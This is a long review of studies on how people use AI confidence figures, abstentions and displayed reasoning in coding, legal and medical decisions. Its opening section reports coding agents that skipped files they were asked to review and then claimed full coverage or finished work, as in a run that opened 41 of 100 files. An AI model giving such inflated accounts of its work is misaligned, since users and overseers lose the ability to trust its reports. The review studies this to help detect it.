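*Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 leading agents by having them review collections of code or documents, then comparing each final report with a record of what the agent had done. In two-thirds of runs, the agent didn't open some of the files it was supposed to review, and in about four-fifths of those runs, or about half of all runs, it didn't tell the user. In the runs with undisclosed gaps, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file. The skipped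 files may explain most of that difference, but a user who knew about them could have reviewed them.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Fable 5 audited a program for security flaws. The agent opened 41 of 100 files and reported that it had read the full source. It found none of the four planted defects, three of which were in files it had never opened. The report listed the parts of the program the agent had supposedly covered, so it would have looked thorough to a manager.

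Reports can also mislead about whether the agent finished the job. Of the unfaithful claims that *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, the agent passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong place. The request it was meant to update hadn't changed, and rerunning the tests would not have revealed the mistake.

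Users can detect some omissions if software logs what the agent does. If the agent claims to have read every file, a program can compare the log with the list of files in seconds and show the user what the agent skipped. Better instructions also help. OpenAI reports that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced failures to mention obstacles. Dividing the work among several agents seems less promising, because NolanSmyth and colleagues found that it increased coverage but didn't fix the misleading reports.

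A log can show that an agent opened a file, but not whether it understood the contents. Claude Fable 5 opened the file containing the fourth defect but still missed it. A log also works best when there is a complete list to compare it with. A hospital can list every test in a patient's record, but nobody can list in advance every precedent that matters to a case or every paper that bears on a hypothesis. To find out what the model missed in those fields, someone has to search again without it, which can take as much work as doing the research by hand.

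## Do people use confidence figures and refusals well?

A confidence figure prevents an error only if the professional who sees it acts on it. A refusal works only if the professional then decides at least as well as they would have without the model. Vendors can't check either condition by testing a model alone, so researchers have run experiments with people.

### Do people follow confidence labels?

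Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that participants were more likely to trust an AI's prediction when its stated confidence was above 80%, and more sceptical when it was below 60%. This harms rather than helps people if the stated confidence is a poor guide to which predictions are right.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested both situations. They gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles, each with five options. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, compared with 26% for people working alone in a pilot study.

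After participants saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles with labels the researchers call calibrated, but by only 2 points, which could be chance, on the seven with miscalibrated labels. The other five suggestions were labeled "moderately confident."

This result is weaker evidence for calibration than it appears, because the study used "calibrated" in an unusual sense. The AI was highly confident when it was right and slightly confident when it was wrong, so users could tell from the confidence label whether a suggestion was correct. If an AI is calibrated in the usual sense, one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence is wrong, and the user can't tell which one. The study compared perfect discrimination (an AUROC of 1) with exactly reversed discrimination (an AUROC of 0). It shows how much people can gain from good discrimination, but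 real confidence scores discriminate much less well.

Fregosi and colleagues also found that unwarranted doubt can lead people to reject correct suggestions. They studied people who first answered wrongly and then saw a right suggestion, using an index that is above 1 if most of them kept their answer and below 1 if most switched. It was about 0.5 when the suggestion had a high-confidence label and about 6 when it had a low one. A similar index for people who started with the right answer and saw a wrong suggestion was 0.46 even with a high-confidence label, meaning that most kept their answer. People who have solved a logic puzzle often know they have, which may explain why they were hard to mislead. If a deployer makes a model understate its confidence as a precaution, users may reject many of its right answers.

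Every participant saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so some of the 20-point gain may come from which puzzles had which labels. The participants also had no professional knowledge to draw on.

### The wording of doubt

A deployer also has to decide how to display a probability. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) had people without medical training screen skin for cancer with an AI's help, and varied the presentation of the model's uncertainty, sometimes using frequencies such as "30 out of 100" instead of "30%". The presentation significantly affected how much people relied on the AI, so a hospital can't predict how people will use a probability from its accuracy alone. Dermatologists may be less sensitive to presentation than these participants, who were checking their own skin.

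Chatbots usually express doubt in words, and people's reactions to these vary even more. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Phrase before the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

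The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance. The 40-point difference between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" probably isn't chance, although a model might use the two interchangeably. A lawyer who will skip checking a citation only if it is at least 83% likely to be right can't tell from either phrase whether it meets that threshold.

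"I'm not sure" was also the most common expression of doubt the researchers found in chat models' output. If only 4% of people rely on an answer that begins this way, the phrase works much like a refusal, which is useful when the answer is probably wrong. A 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, cited in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), found that first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" can reduce over-reliance when people look up facts. But if a model uses the phrase for answers that are right 60% of the time, its users will disregard most of the correct ones.

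### When a calibrated figure misleads a sensible user

Confidence figures haven't reliably led to better decisions, including in the experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that even with perfectly calibrated figures, a rational user may be unable to make the best decisions, because the user has to combine the figures with their own opinion.

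A user counts as rational here if more confidence, whether the model's or their own, never makes them less willing to act. For example, a rational doctor who would treat a patient when the model's figure is 70% and the doctor's own suspicion is moderate would also treat if either were higher.

Suppose a doctor sees 300 patients who may have a bacterial infection, and should treat those who are more likely than not to have one. The doctor relies mostly on fever. Neither the doctor nor the model considers whether a patient is on steroids, which can suppress a fever and also make infection more likely.

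| Model's figure | Doctor's suspicion | Patients | Infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Low | 100 | 10 |
| 40% | Low | 50 | 30 |
| 40% | High | 50 | 10 |
| 90% | High | 100 | 90 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since the infection rates among patients given figures of 10%, 40% and 90% match those figures. The doctor's suspicion is informative too. Of the patients who arouse high suspicion, 67% are infected, compared with 27% of the others. But among patients given a figure of 40%, those who seem well are more likely to be infected, because many of them are on steroids.

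The best policy is to treat everyone with a figure of 90%, plus the low-suspicion patients with a figure of 40%. This gets 250 of the 300 decisions right. A rational doctor won't adopt it, because it means treating patients who seem well and not treating patients who seem ill when the model gives both the same figure. A doctor who lets their own suspicion settle the 40% cases gets 210 decisions right, the same number as with no model. Treating only the patients with a figure of 90% gets 240 right, and no rational policy does better.

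Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose aligning the model's confidence with the user's. The two are aligned if the outcome is never less likely when one is higher and the other is at least as high. A developer can achieve this by calibrating the model separately for each level of the user's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the doctor would first record a low or high suspicion. The model would then show 60% for the low-suspicion patients who used to get 40%, and 20% for the high-suspicion ones. A doctor who treated everyone above 50% would get all 250 decisions right. The developer would need records of the doctor's suspicions and of which patients were infected.

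The proof shows that such cases exist, but it doesn't show that they are common. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for them by reanalysing 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks: dating paintings, spotting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing whether someone had a high income. People adjusted their confidence in line with the AI's figure, whatever they had thought at first. People with the AI's help did better than people alone on all four tasks, but better than the AI alone only on recognising cities, where the alignment was closest. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that closer alignment caused the better result.

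### Testing alignment with a card game

In a later experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), the same two researchers varied the alignment within a single task. They recruited 703 people to play a card game. In each of 24 rounds, the player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. The player then saw an AI's probability that the card was red, and could change the guess. The AI's figures were perfectly calibrated by design.

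The researchers set the alignment in three groups of about 100 players by biasing which cards the players saw. In the least aligned group, the cards moved players' impressions closer to the AI's figure, which hid the signs that the figure was too high or too low for that pile.

Players who started with the worse bet ended up with the better one at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups. But the biased cards also made the AI disagree with players less often in the least aligned group, so it had fewer chances to correct them.

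A fourth group provides a cleaner test, because its players saw cards chosen in the same way as the least aligned group's, but with the AI's figures adjusted to fit players' confidence, using data from 302 other players. The adjustment cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but it increased the share of players who ended up with the better bet by only about 2 percentage points. Among those who had started with the worse bet, the evidence for any gain was weak. The best score a rational player could have achieved barely differed between the groups, so the limit proved in 2023 can't explain much of the 15-point gap. A hospital would probably gain more from a model with better discrimination than from realigning the one it has.

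Alignment may help people learn when to trust a model. Suppose a user has four levels of confidence and the model displays ten. Without alignment, the user may have to learn separately what to do in each of the 40 combinations. With perfect alignment, the user has to learn only one cut-off for each of their four levels, because if a displayed figure of 70% is high enough to act on at that level, so is any higher figure.

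Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, make this precise. Let *H* be the number of levels of the user's confidence, *B* the number of levels the model displays, and *T* the number of decisions. The user's regret is the total benefit they can expect to lose, over all *T* decisions, by not knowing the best policy from the start. Without alignment, there are problems on which any learner's regret grows at least in proportion to

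√(*HBT*).

With perfect alignment, a simple algorithm can keep regret to the order of

√(*HT* log *T*),

which doesn't depend on how many levels the model displays.

The researchers then ran several learning algorithms on the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that assumed alignment learned faster than one that didn't on every task except guessing incomes, even though the alignment was imperfect. But the researchers recruited no new participants, so this doesn't show that people learn faster too. The result also depends on the user finding out the right answer after every decision. Doctors often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, so they may not get the feedback they need to work out when to trust a model.

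### Do clinicians decide as if there were no AI?

Researchers usually estimate the benefits of abstention with a simulation. They collect an AI's predictions and professionals' unaided decisions on the same cases, then substitute the professionals' decisions wherever the AI would have abstained. This assumes that a person who knows the AI has abstained will decide as they would have without the AI.

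*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. The clinicians read about real patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease often cause it, and a patient may have several of these or none. For each patient, they judged how likely each cause was and decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions.

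Each clinician reviewed nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw an AI's score from 0 to 100 for every condition. The other 134 saw the same scores except where the system abstained, when the screen showed a message that the model "defers to you". For this second group, the system withheld at least one prediction in three of the six cases. The AI was a purpose-built model that used chest X-rays and patient records, not a reasoning model, but the experiment tested how people respond when a system abstains.

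The system used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. It withheld every wrong prediction, along with some correct ones, which made up about 11% of the predictions withheld. A real system would let some wrong predictions through and withhold more correct ones, so these results probably make abstention look better than it would be in practice.

The table covers only the conditions whose predictions the system would withhold. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from unaided decisions. The diagnosis figures come from the first version of the paper and the treatment figures from a revised one.

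| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of diagnosis | 66% | 56%* | 64% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 27% | 43%* | 21% |
| Accuracy of treatment | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55%* | 41% |

For diagnostic accuracy alone, the usual assumption seems about right. Wrong predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 10 percentage points, and withholding those predictions restored 8 points. The remaining 2-point gap isn't statistically significant.

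But the clinicians made different errors. Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to the unaided level but did not reduce missed treatments. When the AI abstained, clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but that increase wasn't statistically significant.

When the AI wrongly predicted that a condition was unlikely in a patient who had it, clinicians missed 41% of treatments. They missed almost the same share when the AI abstained ("the model defers to you").

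Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in respiratory failure. A hospital that introduced abstention as a safety measure could therefore have more of the dangerous errors, even if its clinicians' overall accuracy barely changed.

The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for missed treatments runs from 22% to 42% without AI and from 31% to 53% with abstention. Clinicians always did the unaided cases first, so tiredness could have affected the later ones, though it wouldn't obviously make them miss more treatments without also making them give more unnecessary ones. They were also filling in an online survey for a $50 gift card, with no real patients at risk.

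Correct predictions helped clinicians about as much when the system sometimes abstained as when it showed every prediction. On conditions where the AI's prediction was right and the system showed it, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose from 80% without AI to 86% with the system that sometimes abstained and 85% with the one that never did.

### Why silence affected treatment

Jabbour and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that clinicians took the AI's silence to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. The researchers had tried to prevent this by not letting clinicians continue until they had chosen the statement that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. If this explanation is right, a line in the training materials won't fix the problem.

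Another possible explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely if it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia has heart failure in mind, so pneumonia may seem less likely than before.

Clinicians may also have needed more practice with the tool. Among those who had used decision-support software at work, the rate of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher when the AI abstained than when there was no AI, compared with 13 points higher among those who hadn't. But only 78 clinicians had that experience, and they were more likely to be older, male and physicians, so practice may not explain the difference. The researchers treated the comparison as exploratory and didn't test it for significance.

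An earlier study, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022), found a better result in a simpler task. People looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, and the AI deferred to them on images where it was uncertain. According to Jabbour and colleagues, the study shows that deferral can reduce the harm from inaccurate AI. Participants saw either all of the AI's output or none, so when the AI abstained, there were no other predictions on the screen to draw attention away from the missing one.

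Reasoning models are often used more like the tool in the hospital study. A doctor who asks what is causing a patient's breathlessness gets an answer that covers several conditions, and the model's confidence may be high for some and low for others. If it discusses heart failure but leaves out pneumonia because its confidence is low, the doctor may not realise that it has abstained. Naming the omitted condition and asking the doctor to judge it may not be enough, because clinicians still missed more treatments when Jabbour and colleagues did both.

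A deployer could instead withhold everything about a case when the model is unsure about any part of it, as in the camera study. The doctor would then lose the predictions that raised diagnostic accuracy from 80% to 86%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the model is unsure and how much worse a missed treatment is than an unnecessary one. The hospital would have to test both designs on its own clinicians, because a simulation would assume that the choice of design doesn't affect how they make decisions.

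### How abstaining affects trust in later advice

A model that sometimes abstains may also change how people treat the advice it does give. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this with 455 people, who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their choice. One group received advice on every decision, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of decisions three through six. The researchers compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both received advice.

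| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The difference between the two kinds of user was statistically significant, but the 5-point fall among less confident people could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people get tired of weighing advice against their own judgement, and that abstention gives them a rest. That fits the evidence on alert fatigue. If professionals react the same way, abstention could lead the people most likely to dismiss a model's right answers to accept more of them.

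The comparison may exaggerate this effect. Each question had two equally good options. On the two decisions where one group got no advice, the second group got a recommendation to switch to the other good option, even if they had already chosen well. Confident people in the second group may have been reacting to needless corrections as much as to the amount of advice. The "experts" were the 115 people who rated themselves most highly, not financial professionals.

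Exploratory results suggest that abstention made confident people more accurate by leading them to accept more of the advice that would improve their decisions. But all of the AI's advice was sound, so the study can't show whether they would also have accepted more wrong advice. The researchers had told participants that the AI would give advice when its input was judged to be beneficial, but it abstained at random. Confident people therefore accepted more of the AI's advice even though its abstentions carried no information about the quality of that advice. A vendor could in principle get the same increase from a model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and a deployer that measured only acceptance wouldn't know whether decisions had improved.

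## Does showing the reasoning help people catch errors?

Showing a model's reasoning might help a professional find a mistake, whereas a confidence figure can only prompt them to check the answer. For example, a lawyer who reads how a model worked out a filing deadline may notice that it counted from the wrong date. But the reasoning could also make the wrong deadline more convincing and the lawyer less likely to look up the date.

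To distinguish these effects, an experiment must measure separately how often people accept the model's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. If seeing the reasoning helps people catch errors, they will accept fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones, whereas if it merely persuades them, they will accept more of both. Overall accuracy is not enough to distinguish the effects, because persuasion alone can improve it when the model is right more often than the user.

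### Traces and summaries

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people an AI chat window and ten logic problems like those on the American law-school admission test. One group saw only the AI's answer, a second saw a summary of its reasoning with the answer, and a third saw the full reasoning trace and had to press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the AI was right half the time.

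| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries of the reasoning raised trust but not scores. This is the most useful result for a deployer because leading vendors show summaries and GPT-5 produced the output for both groups in this comparison. The summary group also took longer, averaging 59 minutes against 43, though they spent some of that time on extra questions about the reasoning.

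The lower score with full traces is harder to interpret. GPT-5's full traces aren't available, so the researchers used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. They picked problems on which the two models scored the same. But participants could also ask the AI follow-up questions, and the smaller model may have answered those less well. The button was another difference. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their experiment can't show that a full trace is worse than a summary from the same model.

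Participants' descriptions of how they worked suggest what went wrong. Most of those who saw the AI's reasoning did not work out an answer first and then compare it with that reasoning. Only 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group did this, while 35% and 28% used the AI as their main source of answers.

The scores combine problems that the AI got right with those it got wrong, so they can't show how many of its errors people caught. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured this directly. They recruited 125 high-school graduates, divided them into five groups of 25, and showed each person DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were wrong. Few participants could solve the problems themselves, so the rest had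 to judge the answers mostly from what was on the screen.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

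Two claims in the paper's abstract don't match these figures. One-sided explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but people who saw traces accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. The abstract describes both formats as increasing acceptance whether or not the answer was correct. Full traces also improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as much as the two-sided explanation did, and people in both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. The abstract describes the two-sided explanation as the only format that improved this ability.

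Traces also did not increase what Palod and colleagues call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust was 41.9% with traces, and the group that saw only the answer had the highest rate, 47.3%.

The sample is too small to settle much. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two groups could easily be due to chance, and the real margin is wider because each person made several judgements. The 7-point fall in wrong answers accepted with two-sided explanations and the 4-point rise with one-sided ones are both well within that margin.

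Even if these figures are exact, none of the formats would help people improve on an accurate model. With full traces, participants rejected 46% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones, a ratio of 1.8. That ratio is high enough to help when the model is right half the time. At 90% accuracy, however, right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so the ratio would have to exceed nine. People would probably reject fewer answers from a model they knew to be that accurate, but they would also have to get much better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

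### Which formats make errors visible?

A model can lay out the same reasoning in different ways, and some may make mistakes easier to spot. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve school arithmetic problems, logic puzzles, and factual questions that drew on several documents, with its reasoning laid out in six formats. They planted a single error in some of the solutions, either a miscalculation or a false premise, and asked 50 people to find the faulty step if there was one.

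| Format | Preferred by | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

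The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was one of the worst for finding errors. A hospital that chooses the display its staff like best could therefore make mistakes harder to find. But Lim and colleagues overstate the conflict between preference and performance. The popular format beat plain step-by-step reasoning by only two votes out of 50, and the format that divided the task into smaller problems was both well liked and good for locating errors. The false-alarm rates are also too imprecise to rank the formats. They are consistent with about two false alarms in 26 solutions for step-by-step reasoning and five in 24 for the format that divided the task.

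Participants located 95.5% of the errors, a far better result than any in the other experiments, and much of the difference is due to the conditions. The solutions averaged about four steps, whereas a reasoning model's raw trace can run to many pages. The researchers kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in every format, so the material was fairly easy. Every planted error was visible in the text, and participants knew they were looking for one. A doctor reading a model's advice at the end of a clinic has none of these advantages. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary readers can find a faulty step in a short argument when they look for it.

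### Explanations in medical decisions

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on prescribing. It recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years from a Chinese teaching hospital. For each of 15 cases, the students divided 100 points among five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be the right prescription. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time, and divided the points again. About half of the students also saw a paragraph of medical reasoning.

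The researchers defined accuracy as the share of points that a student gave to the right drug.

| | No explanation | Explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Explanations increased both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. Because the AI was usually right, the average gain was 3.3 points. But this higher average doesn't mean that people caught more errors. The students had scored 61.7% on similar questions without help, so anything that made them agree with the AI more often was likely to raise their accuracy. A deployer could have achieved much the same by telling them to follow its advice.

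The harm fell mainly on students who had started with the right drug. They kept 35.7% of their points on that drug after seeing wrong advice without an explanation, but only 21.3% when the wrong advice came with one. These are the cases in which a clinician's check is supposed to protect patients from the model's mistakes.

The study also tested whether probabilities would make students more careful. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw the AI's top two choices with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%. These are the results when the AI was wrong:

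| Form of the advice | No explanation | Explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 10.4% | 7.3% | −3.1 points |
| Two options with probabilities | 18.2% | 11.6% | −6.6 points |

Explanations reduced students' accuracy by about a third, whether or not the students also saw probabilities. The published standard errors imply that the difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance, so the table supports a weaker claim than Khanna and colleagues' conclusion that probabilities amplify the harm from explanations. The students who saw probabilities also had more accuracy to lose, because probabilities without an explanation raised it from 10.4% to 18.2%. Adding the explanation removed most of that gain, so a hospital that pays for well-calibrated probabilities should test whether the text beside them cancels the benefit.

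The sizes of these effects are also uncertain because they differ between versions of the paper. An earlier, undated version, Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, describes the same 257 students and 3,855 decisions but reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. It gives the average effect as 3.2 points, although its own figures imply about 1.9. It also attributes a 14.4-point loss to students who were unsure at the start, while the later version attributes a loss of that size to students who were initially right. A deployer should probably rely only on the direction of the main effects, which is the same in both versions.

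*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results from a smaller randomised trial of 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, but correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

### Laypeople and physicians

Medical students may be easier to mislead than practising doctors. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) studied both laypeople and primary care physicians. The 623 laypeople each judged whether 12 photographs of skin showed melanoma or a harmless mole. An image-recognition model was right on ten of the 12. Everyone saw the model's prediction and confidence, and some groups also saw an explanation. The table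 gives the change from people's unaided accuracy.

| What laypeople saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map of the important areas | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation from GPT-4V | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation raised accuracy the most when the model was right and lowered it the most when the model was wrong. It gave the largest average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the model was right on five images out of six. On these figures, adding a written explanation raises average accuracy as long as the model is right more than about 58% of the time. That calculation counts all errors equally, which is hard to defend here, because someone persuaded by the explanation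 that a melanoma is harmless may not see a doctor until it has spread.

The 153 physicians seemed much harder to mislead, since the model's wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation they saw. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, describes clinical expertise as a firewall against the model's errors.

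The physicians' results are less reassuring than that. They had to name the skin condition from a photograph, which was harder than the laypeople's task. Without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. They also made limited use of right advice. The AI was right in about four cases out of five, but with its help the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 33% of the time. The right condition was among their top three in about 60% of cases, so they often listed it without putting it first. Some of what looks like resistance to errors may be a general reluctance to adopt the AI's suggestions.

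Results from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians are better evidence that expertise matters. The students were more likely to be right only when the AI was right, which Xu and colleagues treat as a sign of deference. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians also deferred, more so when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis, and most when the suggestion came with a written explanation.

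### Why fluent explanations persuade

An explanation can help someone judge an answer only if explanations of right answers tend to differ from explanations of wrong ones. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds that the answer is right, after reading = odds before reading × P(*e* | right) / P(*e* | wrong),

where *e* is an explanation as good as the one on the screen. If the model writes equally good explanations for its right and wrong answers, the fraction is 1 and reading the explanation shouldn't change the odds at all.

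Readers often act as if a model were right more often than it is. Suppose a model is right 73% of the time, or odds of 2.7 to 1, and a doctor treats a fluent explanation as twice as likely to accompany a right answer as a wrong one. The doctor's estimate rises to 5.4 to 1, or 84%. A doctor who accepts anything above 80% will now accept every answer with a fluent explanation, including the 27% that are wrong.

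People have some reason to treat a rich explanation as a sign that an answer is right, because this inference works better when the explanation comes from a person. Khanna and colleagues cite research by Graeber and colleagues (2024) in which people's explanations helped true claims spread more than false ones, partly because the explanations for right answers were richer. But a language model can produce a rich explanation even when it recommends the wrong drug.

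Khanna and colleagues estimated how accurate the students thought the AI was from how far they moved towards its advice. When the AI was right, the estimate was 84% without explanations and 88% with them. When it was wrong, the estimates were 76% and 79%. Explanations made the AI seem more accurate by a similar amount whether it was right or wrong, as the fluency account predicts.

The experiment on exam problems gives mixed support. People accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they rated helpful, and 44% of those answers were wrong. When they rated a trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers and judged them more accurately. A helpful rating was therefore a poor sign that an answer was right, although people rated the trace after judging the answer and may have based the rating on that judgement. However, seeing traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points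 without raising acceptance of wrong ones. If this holds up in a larger sample, DeepSeek-R1's traces contained signs of whether an answer was right, and people with little expertise could use some of them.

Fluent reasoning may also make people overrate themselves. In the law-school experiment, traces and summaries made the AI more enjoyable and interesting, and people who enjoyed it more overestimated their scores by more. Fernandes and colleagues think that participants took the smoothness of the exchange as a sign that they were doing well. The link between enjoyment and overestimation is only a correlation, and people in every group overestimated themselves. But mistaking a smooth exchange for good performance would explain why a professional can read an argument, feel that they have checked it, and still miss the error.

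Tone can have a similar effect. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varied the soundness and tone of AI reasoning about moral scenarios, and found that a confident tone made people worse at noticing errors but did not make them rely on the AI less. Tone may also have affected the skin study, since Xu and colleagues note that their prompt could have made GPT-4V sound confident. If so, the wording caused part of the harm, and a deployer could reduce it by changing the prompt.

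### Sources and visible inconsistencies

The fluency account predicts that people will catch more errors when they can see a feature that is more common in wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people and general-knowledge questions. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or its explanation was inconsistent.

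Readers without specialist knowledge still have reason to doubt an explanation that contradicts itself. If a model puts a contract's notice period at 30 days in one sentence and 60 in the next, anyone can see that at least one figure is wrong. But deployers can't count on contradictions to reveal errors, because training a model to write more coherently may remove the contradictions from its explanations without correcting its answers.

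Sources can help people catch errors only if people open them. An unopened source may still make an answer look more reliable, like any other part of a fluent explanation.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) shows that even a correct explanation can do harm. In its experiment, 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays with an AI's help. Explanations improved their performance when correct ones came with correct advice, or poor ones with wrong advice. But when wrong advice came with a correct explanation, the explanation misled people into agreeing. This can happen when a model describes a patient's symptoms accurately but draws the wrong conclusion. A doctor who checks the symptoms will find no mistake and may take that as support for the diagnosis.

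### When explanations do better

Most of these participants were students or laypeople, and many had no way to check what they read. Defenders of displayed reasoning can fairly reply that professionals have the knowledge and sources to check it. On this view, the experiments show only that people are easily persuaded by arguments they can't judge.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) compared how accurately 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma when they saw only an AI's prediction and when they also saw an explanation. Their average accuracy, weighting cancers and harmless moles equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with the explanation. The gain was modest and uneven, since 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The higher average could come from dermatologists accepting more of the AI's correct predictions, without catching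 more of its wrong ones.

Other evidence suggests that a medical qualification isn't enough to catch a model's errors. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw a biased model's output with explanations, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. Expertise probably protects people more when an explanation contradicts something they know than when it is medically sensible but the model weighed the evidence badly.

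The case for showing the reasoning is stronger for tasks where readers can check each step, such as the hardest mazes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment and the short solutions with planted errors. It is weaker for a choice between two plausible diagnoses, which depends on weighing the evidence.

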